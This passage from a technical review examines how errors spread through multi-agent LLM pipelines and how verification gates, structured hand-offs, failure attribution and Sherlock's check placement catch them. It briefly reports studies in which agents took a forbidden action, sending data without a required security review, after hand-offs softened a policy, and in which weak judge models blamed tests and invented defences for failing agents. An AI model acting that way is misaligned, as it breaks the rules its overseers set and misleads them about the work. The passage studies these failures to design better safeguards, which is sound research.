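The multiplication is valid only if *s₂* is the share of errors escaping gate 1 that also escape gate 2, and likewise for each later gate. The paper's numbers don't meet this condition. Gate 1 caught 261 of the 346 figures and missed 85. If gate 2 had caught 51.7% of those 85, and gate 3 had caught 10.7% of the remaining 41, the three gates would have caught about 309, or 89%. They actually caught 266, or 76.9%. The other 80, or 23.1%, passed every gate, more than twice as many as the formula predicts.

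The problem seems to be the denominator. The confidence intervals suggest that each gate's rate is a share of all the planted figures, including those that agents had already removed by the time the gate ran. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to each side. With 41 cases, gate 3's interval would extend 9.5 points each way, but the published interval, from 7.5% to 13.9%, extends only 3.2, which fits 346 cases.

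Gates 2 and 3 together found only 5 (1.5% of all errors) of the 85 errors that gate 1 had missed. This is expected, because the gates run the same program with the same reference values. If the program can't match a figure because of its units, it will often fail to match it again at the next hand-off. Errors that got past gate 1 had an 80/85, or 94%, probability of also escaping gates 2 and 3, whereas the formula assumes 43%.

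The formula also ignores that agents can drop planted figures without a gate catching them. With no gates, every escape probability is 1, so the predicted survival rate is 100%. The measured rate was 60.7%, because the later agents left many planted figures out of their texts. Multiplying the 23.1% that passed every gate by this 60.7% gives 14.0%, which is closer to the measured 16.2% than the original prediction was. The original prediction came as close as it did because this omission makes it too high, while the formula's other fault makes it too low.

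Its forecasts for longer pipelines are therefore unreliable. For a pipeline of six agents, Singh and Pawar expect 8% to 12% of planted figures to survive with gates and more than 60.7% without them. But in the ungated runs, the share of planted figures still in the text fell at every stage, from 96.8% in the notes to 92.2%, 65.9% and 60.7%, and it would keep falling if further stages behaved the same way. The measure apparently counts only the planted number itself, so a narrative that drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% would count as clean. The real damage may be greater in all three conditions.

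Gate 3's 10.7% is the basis for the claim that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. A fairer measure is the share of the planted figures still in the text that each gate caught. Assuming that every catch was of a figure still present, the rates are much higher:

| | Planted figures in the text it checked | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 335 | 261 | 78% |
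| Gate 2 | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| Gate 3 | 85 | 37 | 44% |

Gate 2 did almost as well on the analyst's calculations as gate 1 did on the raw notes. Gate 3 did worse, but its 85 figures had already got past two gates or past agents that ignored the warnings, so they were probably the hardest. The experiment can't show how gate 3 would do on new errors.

The first gate's importance is also less clear than its 75.4% suggests. It flagged 261 figures, but 243 planted figures were still in the analyst's text. (The analyst may have quoted some of them only to say they were wrong, which number matching can't distinguish from relying on them.) Gate 2 then flagged 179, at least 174 of them for the second time, and only 85 remained in the writer's narrative. That is a 65% drop from the analyst's text, compared with 29% between the same stages in the ungated runs. The repeated warning may have caused much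 of the drop, or the writer may have acted on the first one. Singh and Pawar didn't test a pipeline with gate 1 alone, which would have shown which explanation is right.

The paper's advice to start with the first gate is still reasonable for errors in the researcher's notes, because that gate finds nearly everything this program can find, before later agents use the figures. But the claim that gate 1 is worth more than the other two combined holds only for detecting errors. It is unproven for whether errors survive. Each gate takes about 0.3 seconds, so an operator with such a program has little reason to leave any out. The choice matters when the gate is a person or an expensive model. Sherlock, a system that selects which stages to verify, ranks the positions differently.

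### Errors the experiment left out

Every error was planted right after stage 1, which favors the first gate. This can show where those errors are easiest to find, but not where errors usually start. In real use, the analyst might divide by the wrong year's costs, or the writer might turn a fall into a rise. Gate 1 can't catch either mistake because it runs before they are made. The writer's mistake would also come after gate 2, so only gate 3 and the end review could catch it.

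The planted errors were also all of one kind. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorts 824 errors at hand-offs between agents into four types: corrupted intermediate results (37%), missing content (29%), ambiguous references (27%), and mismatches between the work and the agent's role (7%). A program that looks for wrong numbers can find only some of the first type. If the researcher forgets to record that a cost includes a one-off charge, the program would miss the omission because the numbers in the notes would still be correct.

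Even some wrong numbers would be hard to catch. The planted changes were all well above the gates' 2% tolerance, and Singh and Pawar acknowledge that errors under 5% could be harder to detect. A common mistake in reading tables is to copy last year's figure from the neighboring column. Because that figure is in the filing, a matcher that accepts any number it finds there might let it through. The bus report has the same weakness, since the price of the wrong bus model is also on the manufacturer's page.

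The gates' greatest advantage was having correct values to check against. The experimenters had these because FinanceBench supplies answers and evidence, and because they had introduced the errors themselves. Real pipelines often lack such values, so a more realistic gate would check each number against the page of the filing that the researcher cited. This is feasible for company accounts, but harder when the source is an interview or a web page that has since changed. Such a gate would catch fewer errors and raise more false alarms, and nobody has measured how much of the 44-point difference between no checks and gates would remain.

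### Hand-offs that carry their sources

If rewriting makes an error hard to check, another remedy is to rewrite less. Singh and Pawar suggest that structured hand-offs, which pass data in labeled fields or with references to their sources, might preserve the information that gates are meant to check before it is lost, but they did not test any.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied a related loss, in which a rule survives rewriting but is no longer treated as mandatory. In their example, an employee wants to send a summary to a vendor, which requires a security review that hasn't taken place. One agent recognizes the problem, another writes the hand-off, and a third acts on the hand-off without seeing the policy. The hand-off describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, so the third agent acknowledges that it is missing and asks to send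 the summary anyway. After repeated compression, the condition no longer read as binding in 97% of hand-offs, and agents chose the forbidden action in 32% of runs. The researchers deliberately used kinds of rewriting that might weaken a condition and told the last agent to treat the hand-off as authoritative, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work.

Sun and colleagues tested a repair on 64 weakened hand-offs, running each one twice through different executor set-ups. The repair added four fields stating that the action is blocked, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the last agent recognized the block rose from 6% to 99%, and forbidden actions fell from 85% to none. Instead telling the agent to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions almost as far, to 1.6%, but did not correct the hand-off,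 so any other agent that relied on it could still have been misled. An end review that looked only at the action would have passed those runs despite the misleading hand-off.

The most thorough way to apply this idea to figures is to stop describing data in words. In *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an agent keeps its data as objects in a running Python program and refers to them by name. A coordinating agent can place a table in another agent's program, let that agent transform it, and retrieve the result without copying any numbers into a message. In the financial pipeline, the researcher could store Boeing's costs in a cell with a reference to the page of the filing, and the analyst could define the growth rate as a formula over two cells. Correcting a cell and rerunning the formula would then correct the growth rate with almost no rework.

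Ran and colleagues tested a single agent on 30 tasks with stock market data. It completed every data query, compared with 80% for a version that could not place objects in the program and retrieve them, and used about half as many tokens. On charts it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the other version. These results show that agents lose less when data stay out of the text, but the tests did not measure errors passing between agents. The researchers demonstrated multi-agent use only through examples and left measuring it for later. The design also requires every tool to be callable from Python.

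More importantly, a structured object preserves $71.2 billion as faithfully as $63.1 billion, so something still has to check the figure. Structured hand-offs keep an error in a form that a checker can recognize, which can make a later check nearly as good as an early one. If the figure and its source reach the end together, the main reason for a gate between stages is the rework it saves.

A number's link to its source can still break when the writer produces the prose. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to keep that link intact until the reader sees the text. Each number carries a reference to a structured claim, and the software that displays the text compares the number with the claim under a stated rule, such as exact equality or correct rounding. It marks the numbers that match as verified and leaves the rest unmarked. The references make it possible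 to check a narrative at the end, which Singh and Pawar consider nearly hopeless. However, the software doesn't check the claim itself, so if the claim comes from the researcher's notes instead of the filing, the false $71.2 billion is marked as verified.

Hand-offs can guard against this by separating what is on record from what an agent believes. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which is about coding agents that take over unfinished work, describes a hand-off note that does this. In one part, a program lists the changed files and the latest test result. In another, the previous agent gives its own account of the problem. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which messages can only refer to registered facts, not rewrite them, and an agent that receives work has to check the evidence again before relying on it.

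A form can also act as a simple gate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney. A request in plain sentences can omit the departure airport without anyone noticing, but a form would have an empty field, so the booking agent would stop and ask. This catches missing content, which Singh and Pawar's number matcher can't detect, but only where the designer included a field for it.

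Leaving information out of a hand-off can matter just as much. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, agents exchange only documents with a fixed structure. An engineer approves a problem specification and then a simulation plan, and the last agent works from the plan without seeing the specification again. If the plan departs from the specification and the engineer overlooks it, that agent has no specification to check the plan against. For the same reason, the hand-offs in the bus report would need to include the city's original request.

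Preserving sources also helps when an error gets past the checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises operators to log both what each agent received and what it inferred, so that an investigator can trace a fabrication to the agent that introduced it.

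## Finding the faulty stage after a run has failed

A reviewer who rejects the finished bus report may not know which agent should redo its work. An absurd total could come from a price the researcher miscopied, a division the analyst got wrong or a digit the writer dropped. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, and since 2025 they have measured how well language models do it.

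### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, began by defining what the search should find. Take a failed run, correct one step, leave everything before it unchanged and let the run continue from there. If *D* is the set of steps whose correction turns failure into success, the decisive error is the earliest of them:

*t*\* = min *D*.

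The definition needs the word "earliest" because an error can often be corrected at several points. If the researcher copies a wrong price, correcting the notes would fix the report, but so would having the analyst notice and replace the price. Under the definition, the researcher is at fault because its error came first. Harmless mistakes don't count, since correcting them would not make the run succeed.

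The researchers' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Strictly applying the definition would mean correcting each run and rerunning it, but the labellers had to judge from the log what would have happened. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Some of a model's apparent mistakes on these logs may therefore be cases where careful people would also disagree.

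### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to search a log:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive error has just happened, and stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again, until one step remains.

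Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent responsible for a failure, with 53.5% accuracy. The best method for finding the faulty step was to go through the log step by step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reran the three methods on all 184 logs with newer models and added a method of their own, also called DeFA. These are the results with GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best scores:

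| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% |

The older methods do better with newer models, though the two studies averaged their results differently. Binary search has also overtaken step-by-step reading at finding the exact faulty step, with all three models that Deng and colleagues tried.

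Programmers also use binary search to find bugs, but they run a test at each midpoint, whereas the model has to predict which half contains the error. One wrong prediction discards the half that contains it. A log of 64 steps takes six predictions, so a model that is right 85% of the time on each has a 38% chance of ending at the right step. A reliable gate at the midpoint would have replaced the first prediction with a test result.

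Reading the whole log identified the exact step in 18% of logs but came within one step in 47%. A one-step miss may not matter to a pipeline operator, because a stage usually contains many steps and the operator will redo all of them. If each agent handles one stage, the accuracy of identifying the faulty agent is probably a better guide to how often the operator will redo the right stage. It is still a rough guide, because agents in these logs often take several turns instead of working once in a fixed order.

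### Wrong answers that look right

An end reviewer is most likely to miss failures that produce a plausible answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied these failures, excluding runs that crashed or stopped without an answer. Its benchmark has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps. In 443 runs the answer is wrong, and ten annotators with expertise in AI labelled the step responsible, using the same earliest-error rule. They agreed on the step 77.9% of the time before discussion.

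The benchmark measures separately how well models notice a failure and how well they locate it. When GPT-5 read each run in full, it correctly judged whether the answer was wrong in 70.6% of runs, but it found the responsible step in 32.7% of the runs that had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at locating the step, with 41.1%, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Reading step by step raised GPT-5's accuracy at locating the step to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's, but used more than three times as many tokens.

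Liu and colleagues sorted the errors into five categories: planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction (wrong information from the user) and tool use. Reasoning errors were the easiest to locate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 64.4% of them. Tool-use errors were by far the hardest. The five proprietary models found 11.6% of them on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 19.4%.

A tool error may leave nothing in the log that looks wrong. If the researcher never looks up the mileage of the city's current buses, the error is a missing call, which a reader will notice only if they know the call was necessary. A wrong argument can be just as hard to spot if the tool accepts it and returns a normal-looking result.

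These percentages probably understate how well models would do on ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues left out many of the easy cases. Before the labelling, they had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge every run, and removed the runs on which all four agreed.

### Tracing how a step used its information

No later study appears to have published a score on AgentHallu. On Who&When, DeFA seems to have the best results as of October 2026, identifying the agent at fault in 72.3% of cases and the faulty step in 52.7%. DeFA first maps which steps used content from which earlier steps. It then marks steps that may have violated the task's requirements, traces where their information came from and how later steps used it, and has a model choose the decisive error from the steps on these paths. This takes about nine model calls per log.

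In one log, an agent had to count the films that appeared in the top ten of two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps, compared the table with the second agent's reading of it, and correctly identified step 16 as the faulty step. Without the links and their explanations of how each step affected later ones, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, even though the model had the same candidate steps to choose from.

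*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) argues that knowing where information came from isn't enough, because an agent can pass on a wrong figure faithfully or misread a correct one. Its method therefore examines how the receiving agent used its source at selected hand-offs. Across five groups totalling 1,228 failed runs, this identified the faulty step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log did. On three groups of runs, examining only 13% to 23% of the hand-offs worked as well as examining all of them, or better.

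The faulty step remains difficult to find in long runs. DeFA found the exact step 45.8% of the time on Who&When logs of 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of the time on logs of 33 to 130 steps.

Accuracy is much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes. Its builders planted an error in each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs. But simply reading the whole log found it in 69.7% of them, compared with 17.9% on the original logs, so the newer benchmark is evidently much easier.

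One reason may be that planted errors contain cues that make them easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that let a simple predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing any steps. On another benchmark, with both planted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on the planted errors but did worse than GPT-4.1 on the natural ones. DeFA's 52.7% is therefore a better guide than its 80.3% to how it would do on natural failures.

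### What knowing the location saves

Suppose a pipeline has eight stages and one of them is faulty. The operator has saved every stage's output and can restart from any point, and the second attempt always works. There is a perfect gate after stage 4, which the run passed, and the end review then rejected the result. The fault must be in stages 5 to 8. The table gives the number of stages to redo:

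| What the operator knows | Fault in stage 5 | Stage 6 | Stage 7 | Stage 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty stage | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only that the run passed the gate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The gate's record saves four stages, and finding the exact stage saves another 1.5 on average.

If an eight-stage pipeline is reviewed only at the end and a fault is equally likely in any stage, an operator who knows exactly where the fault is redoes 4.5 stages on average. With a reliable gate after stage 4, the operator never redoes more than four, even without diagnosis, because a fault in the first half stops the run before stage 5 starts. The gate therefore saves slightly more rework than perfect diagnosis after an end review, but it adds work to every run, while diagnosis is needed only when a run fails.

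Actual diagnosis is far from perfect. Suppose there is no gate, and a model names the right stage with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. The operator restarts from the named stage and, if the result is still wrong, starts again from the beginning. A correct answer leads to 4.5 redone stages on average. A wrong answer leads to 8.5, because the first restart again takes 4.5 on average, and half of the wrong answers name a stage after the fault, which leaves the fault in place and adds a full rerun of eight. The expected number of redone stages is

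4.5*q* + 8.5(1 − *q*) = 8.5 − 4*q*.

A random guess is right one time in eight, which gives 8, the same as redoing everything. If the model is right 14% of the time, as the best 2025 method was at naming the faulty step, the result is 7.9, so the diagnosis saves almost nothing. At 53% the result is 6.4, and at 72%, DeFA's accuracy at naming the faulty agent, it is 5.6. Accuracy on benchmark logs won't carry over exactly to the stages of a particular pipeline, but the formula shows how much a more accurate diagnosis could save.

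### When the records mislead

If a gate misses an error, its pass record can lead the operator to redo the wrong stages. If the gate after stage 4 catches only 80% of faults, and faults are equally likely in all eight stages, one in six runs that fail at the end has its fault before the gate. An operator who trusts the record in one of those runs redoes stages 5 to 8, gets another wrong result and then has to redo all eight, for a total of 12. Trusting the record still saves work on average, because the operator redoes about 5.3 stages instead of 8.

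The average is less reassuring for errors that the gate can't detect. If the researcher took "cost" to mean purchase price, a gate that compares figures with their sources will pass the notes every time, and the operator will always restart from too late a stage. Passing several gates may also be little better evidence than passing one if they all run the same program, as in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline. A useful record therefore includes what each gate checked and against which sources, as well as whether the work passed.

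Some failures also have more than one cause. Suppose the researcher's price is wrong and the analyst divides by the wrong number, a mistake it would repeat on a rerun. Correcting either error alone still leaves a wrong report, so *D* is empty and the run has no decisive error, although two agents made serious mistakes. Runs with many errors are common in at least one dataset, TRAIL. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that people found 841 errors in its 148 runs, or nearly six per run.

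In *VERSE* (2026), researchers studied how errors combine by planting faults in successful runs and replaying them. Of 3,868 single faults planted across 297 runs, 1,382 (about 36%) made the run fail. When the researchers planted selected pairs of faults together, 81% of the runs failed, more than with either fault alone. Correcting one fault may therefore rescue a run while leaving the other in place, where it can contribute to another failure when something else goes wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for multiple causes by combining the steps that several annotators identified.

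The end review can also reject a correct report, in which case there may be no faulty stage to find. If 20 of every 100 reports are wrong, and the review rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, it rejects 16 wrong reports and 4 correct ones. A model that has to name a faulty stage will wrongly name one in those four cases.

*Verifying the Verifiers* studied the related problem of deciding whether an agent or a defective test is to blame when the agent fails the test. A model that could run code and inspect the results agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agree with one another, but weaker models too often blamed the test and invented plausible defenses of the agent. An operator who lets a model answer that no stage was at fault should therefore ask it for evidence, such as a calculation that someone can repeat.

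## Sherlock: choosing which stages get an automatic check

Gates add to the cost of every run, so an operator who can't afford one after every stage has to choose the stages in advance. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this choice automatically. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, planted faults throughout many workflows to find where a fault does the most damage, and the system puts its checks there.

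### What one check costs

A check can cost far more than the work it examines. Adding one check to one output multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. In the earlier example with four equal stages, checking every stage was cheapest only if a check cost less than about a tenth as much as a stage. To be worth running, the most expensive checks would have to prevent something much worse than rework.

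Sherlock can use five types of check, all of which call language models:

- Self-refine: the model that wrote the answer criticizes it and then revises it.
- Advanced refine: a larger model writes the criticism.
- Self-consistency: the model answers several times, and the majority answer wins.
- Model as judge: a judge compares answers from different models and picks one.
- Debate: several models read one another's answers and revise their own before a judge decides.

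All five can reject or replace an answer, but none uses a new source, so they could easily miss a wrong price in the researcher's notes.

Spending more on checks doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and some checks reduce it. On GTA, a test of tool use, the model was right 65.8% of the time without a check. Self-consistency raised this to 71.4% when a judge model picked one of the existing answers, but lowered it to 39.7% when the same judge wrote a new answer based on them. Ro and colleagues suspect that the judge, a model trained to evaluate text, didn't follow the format instructions. Both versions improved accuracy on HumanEval, a coding test.

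### Where a fault does the most damage

Ro and colleagues had a language model plan workflows for instruction-following, math and coding tasks, then inserted three classes of fault into those workflows. They took the fault frequencies from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail, leaving out control-flow and verification failures.

| Class of fault | What the researchers changed | Share of faults |
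|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its instructions or role | The stage's instructions | 28.6% |
| The agent loses context | Some or all of the history from earlier stages | 18.7% |
| The agent does the work badly | The stage's output | 52.7% |

For each stage *n*, they ran the workflow normally, planted a fault at *n*, reran everything after it and measured how much the final accuracy changed. The stage's sensitivity score is the average change over the possible faults:

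sensitivity(*n*) = E[Δ].

Suppose that faults at the researcher's stage lower final accuracy by 30 points if they change its instructions, 10 if they remove context and 20 if they corrupt its output. The stage's score is then 0.286 × 30 + 0.187 × 10 + 0.527 × 20, or about 21 points. The study used models with the randomness in their word choice turned off, so that differences in accuracy came from the faults, not chance.

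The experiment covered more than 100 workflow graphs and produced over 15,000 execution traces. Faults in the final stage did the most damage, followed by faults in the first stage. Faults in the middle stages did the least, because later agents could often correct the errors. Among the middle stages, those that merged many inputs were more sensitive to faults.

The final stage ranks first almost as a direct result of Sherlock's method, since no later stage can repair a corrupted answer. Sherlock's first check is therefore an end review, and its second is a gate after the first stage. Singh and Pawar advise starting with the first gate, but they planted errors only in the first agent's notes, not in the last agent's work.

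The number of later stages that read an output made little or no difference. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that errors at a hub spread much further than errors at a worker, because they counted the agents that adopted an error, while Ro and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single final answer. By Ro and colleagues' measure, a wrong figure that reaches three agents does no more damage than one that reaches a single agent if both lead to the same wrong answer.

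The sensitivity score measures the damage once a fault has occurred, not how often a stage goes wrong, although Ro and colleagues describe the top-ranked stages as error-prone. An operator needs both numbers. A stage with a sensitivity of 40 points that fails in 2% of runs lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on average. A stage with a sensitivity of 15 points that fails in 20% of runs lowers it by 3 points, so checking that stage would help more, provided that a check would catch errors equally well at both.

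### Three checks for six stages

The placement algorithm uses only the shape of the graph, which lets it handle a workflow that a planner has just generated. It works as follows:

1. Put the final stage at the top of a list.
2. Add the first stage.
3. Add the middle stages, starting with the one that has the most inputs.
4. Check as many stages from the top of the list as the budget allows.

Suppose the bus report has six stages and the budget covers three checks. One agent turns the city's request into questions, three agents research prices, energy use and repairs, a fifth combines their findings, and a sixth writes the report.

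| Stage | Inputs from other stages | Place in the list | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 2. Prices | 1 | 4 to 6 (tie) | No |
| 3. Energy use | 1 | 4 to 6 (tie) | No |
| 4. Repairs | 1 | 4 to 6 (tie) | No |
| 5. Comparison | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 6. Report | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The algorithm has no rule for breaking the tie between the three research stages. In a plain chain, every middle stage has one input, so the algorithm places the first two checks but has no rule for placing the rest. It also counts checks instead of adding up their costs, although one type of check can cost many times as much as another.

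Ro and colleagues compared this placement with random and evenly spaced placement, using the same method to choose the type of check. Their placement produced more accurate results on a smaller budget. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from always checking the final stage, which random placement of three checks among six stages misses half the time. The study also didn't test using the entire budget on a more thorough end review, which would have been a stronger comparison. Two of the three benchmarks had also supplied workflows for the fault injection, so the results are weaker evidence for new kinds of task.

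### Choosing the type of check

Once Sherlock has chosen a stage, it picks the type of check. For a check *v* and a task τ, the score is

*U*(*v*, τ) = *P*(*v*, τ) − λ*C*(*v*, τ),

where *P* is the gain in accuracy, *C* is the extra cost and λ is the amount of accuracy the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose self-consistency adds 10 points of accuracy at a cost of 5, and debate adds 11 points at a cost of 20. With λ at 0.5, self-consistency scores 7.5 and debate scores 1. With λ at 0.05, they score 9.75 and 10, so debate wins narrowly.

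Sherlock has to predict the scores, because a check's gain can't be measured until the check has run. Ro and colleagues trained a small model on prompts for which they had measured every check's gain and cost. Training made the model more likely to choose checks that scored above the average for a prompt, and less likely to choose the others. Given a new stage's prompt, the model picks the check with the highest predicted preference.

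Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over the same workflows without checks across the three benchmarks (CoTCollection for following instructions, OMEGA for math and LiveCodeBench for coding). It was also more accurate than AFlow, which searches for a good workflow by repeatedly adding steps such as debate, and its checks cost 26.0% less. Sherlock, which chooses checks by prompt, was also more accurate and cheaper than a simpler version that chose one type of check for each of four task categories (instructions, coding, math and tool use).

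The agents in these experiments ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so the checks would probably help less and be harder to justify.

### Starting the next stage before the check finishes

Slow checks delay the rest of the pipeline. Sherlock avoids much of this delay through speculative execution, starting the next stage immediately while the check runs in the background. If the check confirms the output, Sherlock keeps the later work. If the check changes the output substantially, Sherlock discards everything that depended on the old output and continues from the corrected version.

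Suppose three stages take 10 seconds each, and a check on the first takes 25 seconds. An operator who waits for the check gets a result after 55 seconds. With speculation, the second and third stages run during the check and finish at 30 seconds, and the check finishes at 35. If the check confirms the output, the verified result is ready 20 seconds sooner. If it doesn't, the last two stages run again and finish at 55 seconds, the same as with waiting, but the operator pays for both runs.

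If *m* is the probability that the check leaves the output unchanged, the average time is

35*m* + 55(1 − *m*) = 55 − 20*m* seconds.

This comes to 39 seconds if *m* is 0.8 and 53 seconds if *m* is 0.1. If each rollback also takes 5 seconds to stop the running stages and restore the saved state, the average becomes 60 − 25*m*, which is 40 seconds at 0.8 and 57.5 at 0.1. Speculation is then slower than waiting when *m* is below 0.2. On instruction, coding and math tasks, most checks left the output unchanged more than 60% to 80% of the time. On tool-use tasks, some checks left it unchanged only 10% to 13% of the time, so speculation there could easily add expense without saving time.

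The expected waste is 1 − *m* times the cost of the stages that ran early, including any checks on them. Sherlock limits it by running ahead only with stages that should finish before the check does, and operators can set a maximum. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for putting a price on the choice. If speculation succeeds with probability *P*, saves *L* seconds worth λ dollars each, and wastes *C* dollars when it fails, its expected value is

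*P* × *L* × λ − (1 − *P*) × *C*.

Here λ is a price for time, unlike in Sherlock's formula. For an analyst who earns $100 an hour, the 20 seconds in the example are worth about 56 cents. If the two early stages cost 10 cents, speculation pays when *P* is above about 15%. Fareed warns that the rule assumes spare computing capacity. On busy servers, speculative work can delay other people's runs.

Ro and colleagues measured the savings against the same system without speculation:

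| Benchmark | Less time until the last stage finished | Less time until the last check finished |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The headline figure of 48.7% is therefore the best of three averages. The first column covers answers that may still change, so a user who acts on one loses some of the checks' protection. The slowest runs improved least on the math benchmark, where the 99th percentile of both times fell by only about 5%.

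Sherlock's rollback rule can miss important corrections in reports full of figures. For instruction and tool-use tasks, Sherlock rolls back only if a correction is substantial, which it judges by how much wording the old and new outputs share. A corrected bus price may change only one word in a sentence of twenty, so Sherlock could keep a comparison based on the wrong price. Ro and colleagues found that none of their similarity measures worked for code or math, so Sherlock always rolls back after a correction in those tasks. It should do the same for corrected numbers in prose.

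### Actions that rollback can't undo

Speculation is safe only if a wrong start has no lasting effect outside the pipeline, since rollback can't unsend an email. The expected-value formula leaves out such effects because *C* covers only wasted computation.

Fareed therefore allows speculation on a stage only if the stage has no outside effects (such as looking up a price), can be repeated without harm (such as overwriting the same database entry), or has effects that the system holds back until the check has passed (such as an email left in a queue). Any other stage has to wait for the check, however likely the check is to pass.

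Requiring high confidence is a poor substitute for blocking irreversible actions until they are verified. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 tool calls in which a system ran predicted calls before verifying them. With no restriction, the system carried out 124 wrong irreversible actions. It still carried out 40 when unsafe calls required a confidence of at least 0.7. It carried out none when a rule blocked early execution of every tool with declared irreversible effects, although this depends on developers declaring those effects correctly.

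*Atomix* (2026) lets agents continue working but holds back irreversible effects until the system commits the whole transaction. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. For the bus report, the agent could draft the email to the manufacturer during the check, and the system would send it afterwards.

### When the ranking holds

Middle stages rank last in Sherlock because later agents can often repair their errors, but not every pipeline gives those agents the means to do so. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, using 120 math word problems and a four-stage pipeline. They planted a wrong result in the first stage and varied how many later stages could see the original problem.

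When each agent saw only the previous agent's output, the pipeline kept just 23% to 37% of its fault-free accuracy on three of the four models. When all the later agents could also see the original problem, it kept about 70%. (On the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was so low without the fault that the fault had no detectable effect.) Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the second stage alone. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of accuracy kept from 37% to 76% and added about 60 tokens to a run of roughly 918, far less computation than Sherlock's heavier checks require.

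Passing along everything the earlier agents had written didn't have the same effect, because that history contained the fault. An inspector agent that could see the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than one that couldn't. With both Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. On pipelines with no fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 points with Llama. An operator should therefore give both the later agents and the checkers the city's original request before deciding which stages to check.

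Bu and colleagues planted faults only in the first stage, so they didn't test Sherlock's ranking directly. Their result does suggest that errors in the middle stages would be more harmful where later agents can't see the task. The type of error probably matters too. Seeing the task doesn't help later agents correct errors in local facts, such as the mileage of the city's current buses, so the stages that collect those facts should rank higher than they do in Sherlock.

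The sensitivity score also requires correct answers, so for a new kind of work Sherlock needs example workflows with records of their runs and the right final results. Benchmarks supply these, but a city has no answer key for a report it is commissioning for the first time. An operator could use older reports that experts have graded, if there are enough of them.

Finally, the score measures only damage to the final answer. A middle stage that emails manufacturers or places orders could do serious harm without affecting the report's accuracy. Its score would be low, so Sherlock might leave it unchecked. Such a stage needs a check that it must pass before it acts, wherever it is in the graph.

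Agents can also be ranked by how much error they introduce themselves, rather than by position. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines these measurements to predict the effect on the whole system. To choose where to intervene, REPA takes each agent's decline in quality and subtracts the part explained by its inputs. If the analyst's work is 30 points worse than normal but the researcher's bad notes account for 25, only 5 points are attributed to the analyst. Adding retrieved documents at the agent REPA selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The baseline had no retrieval at all, so this result is stronger evidence for adding documents than for choosing the right agent.

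### Checks written along with the plan

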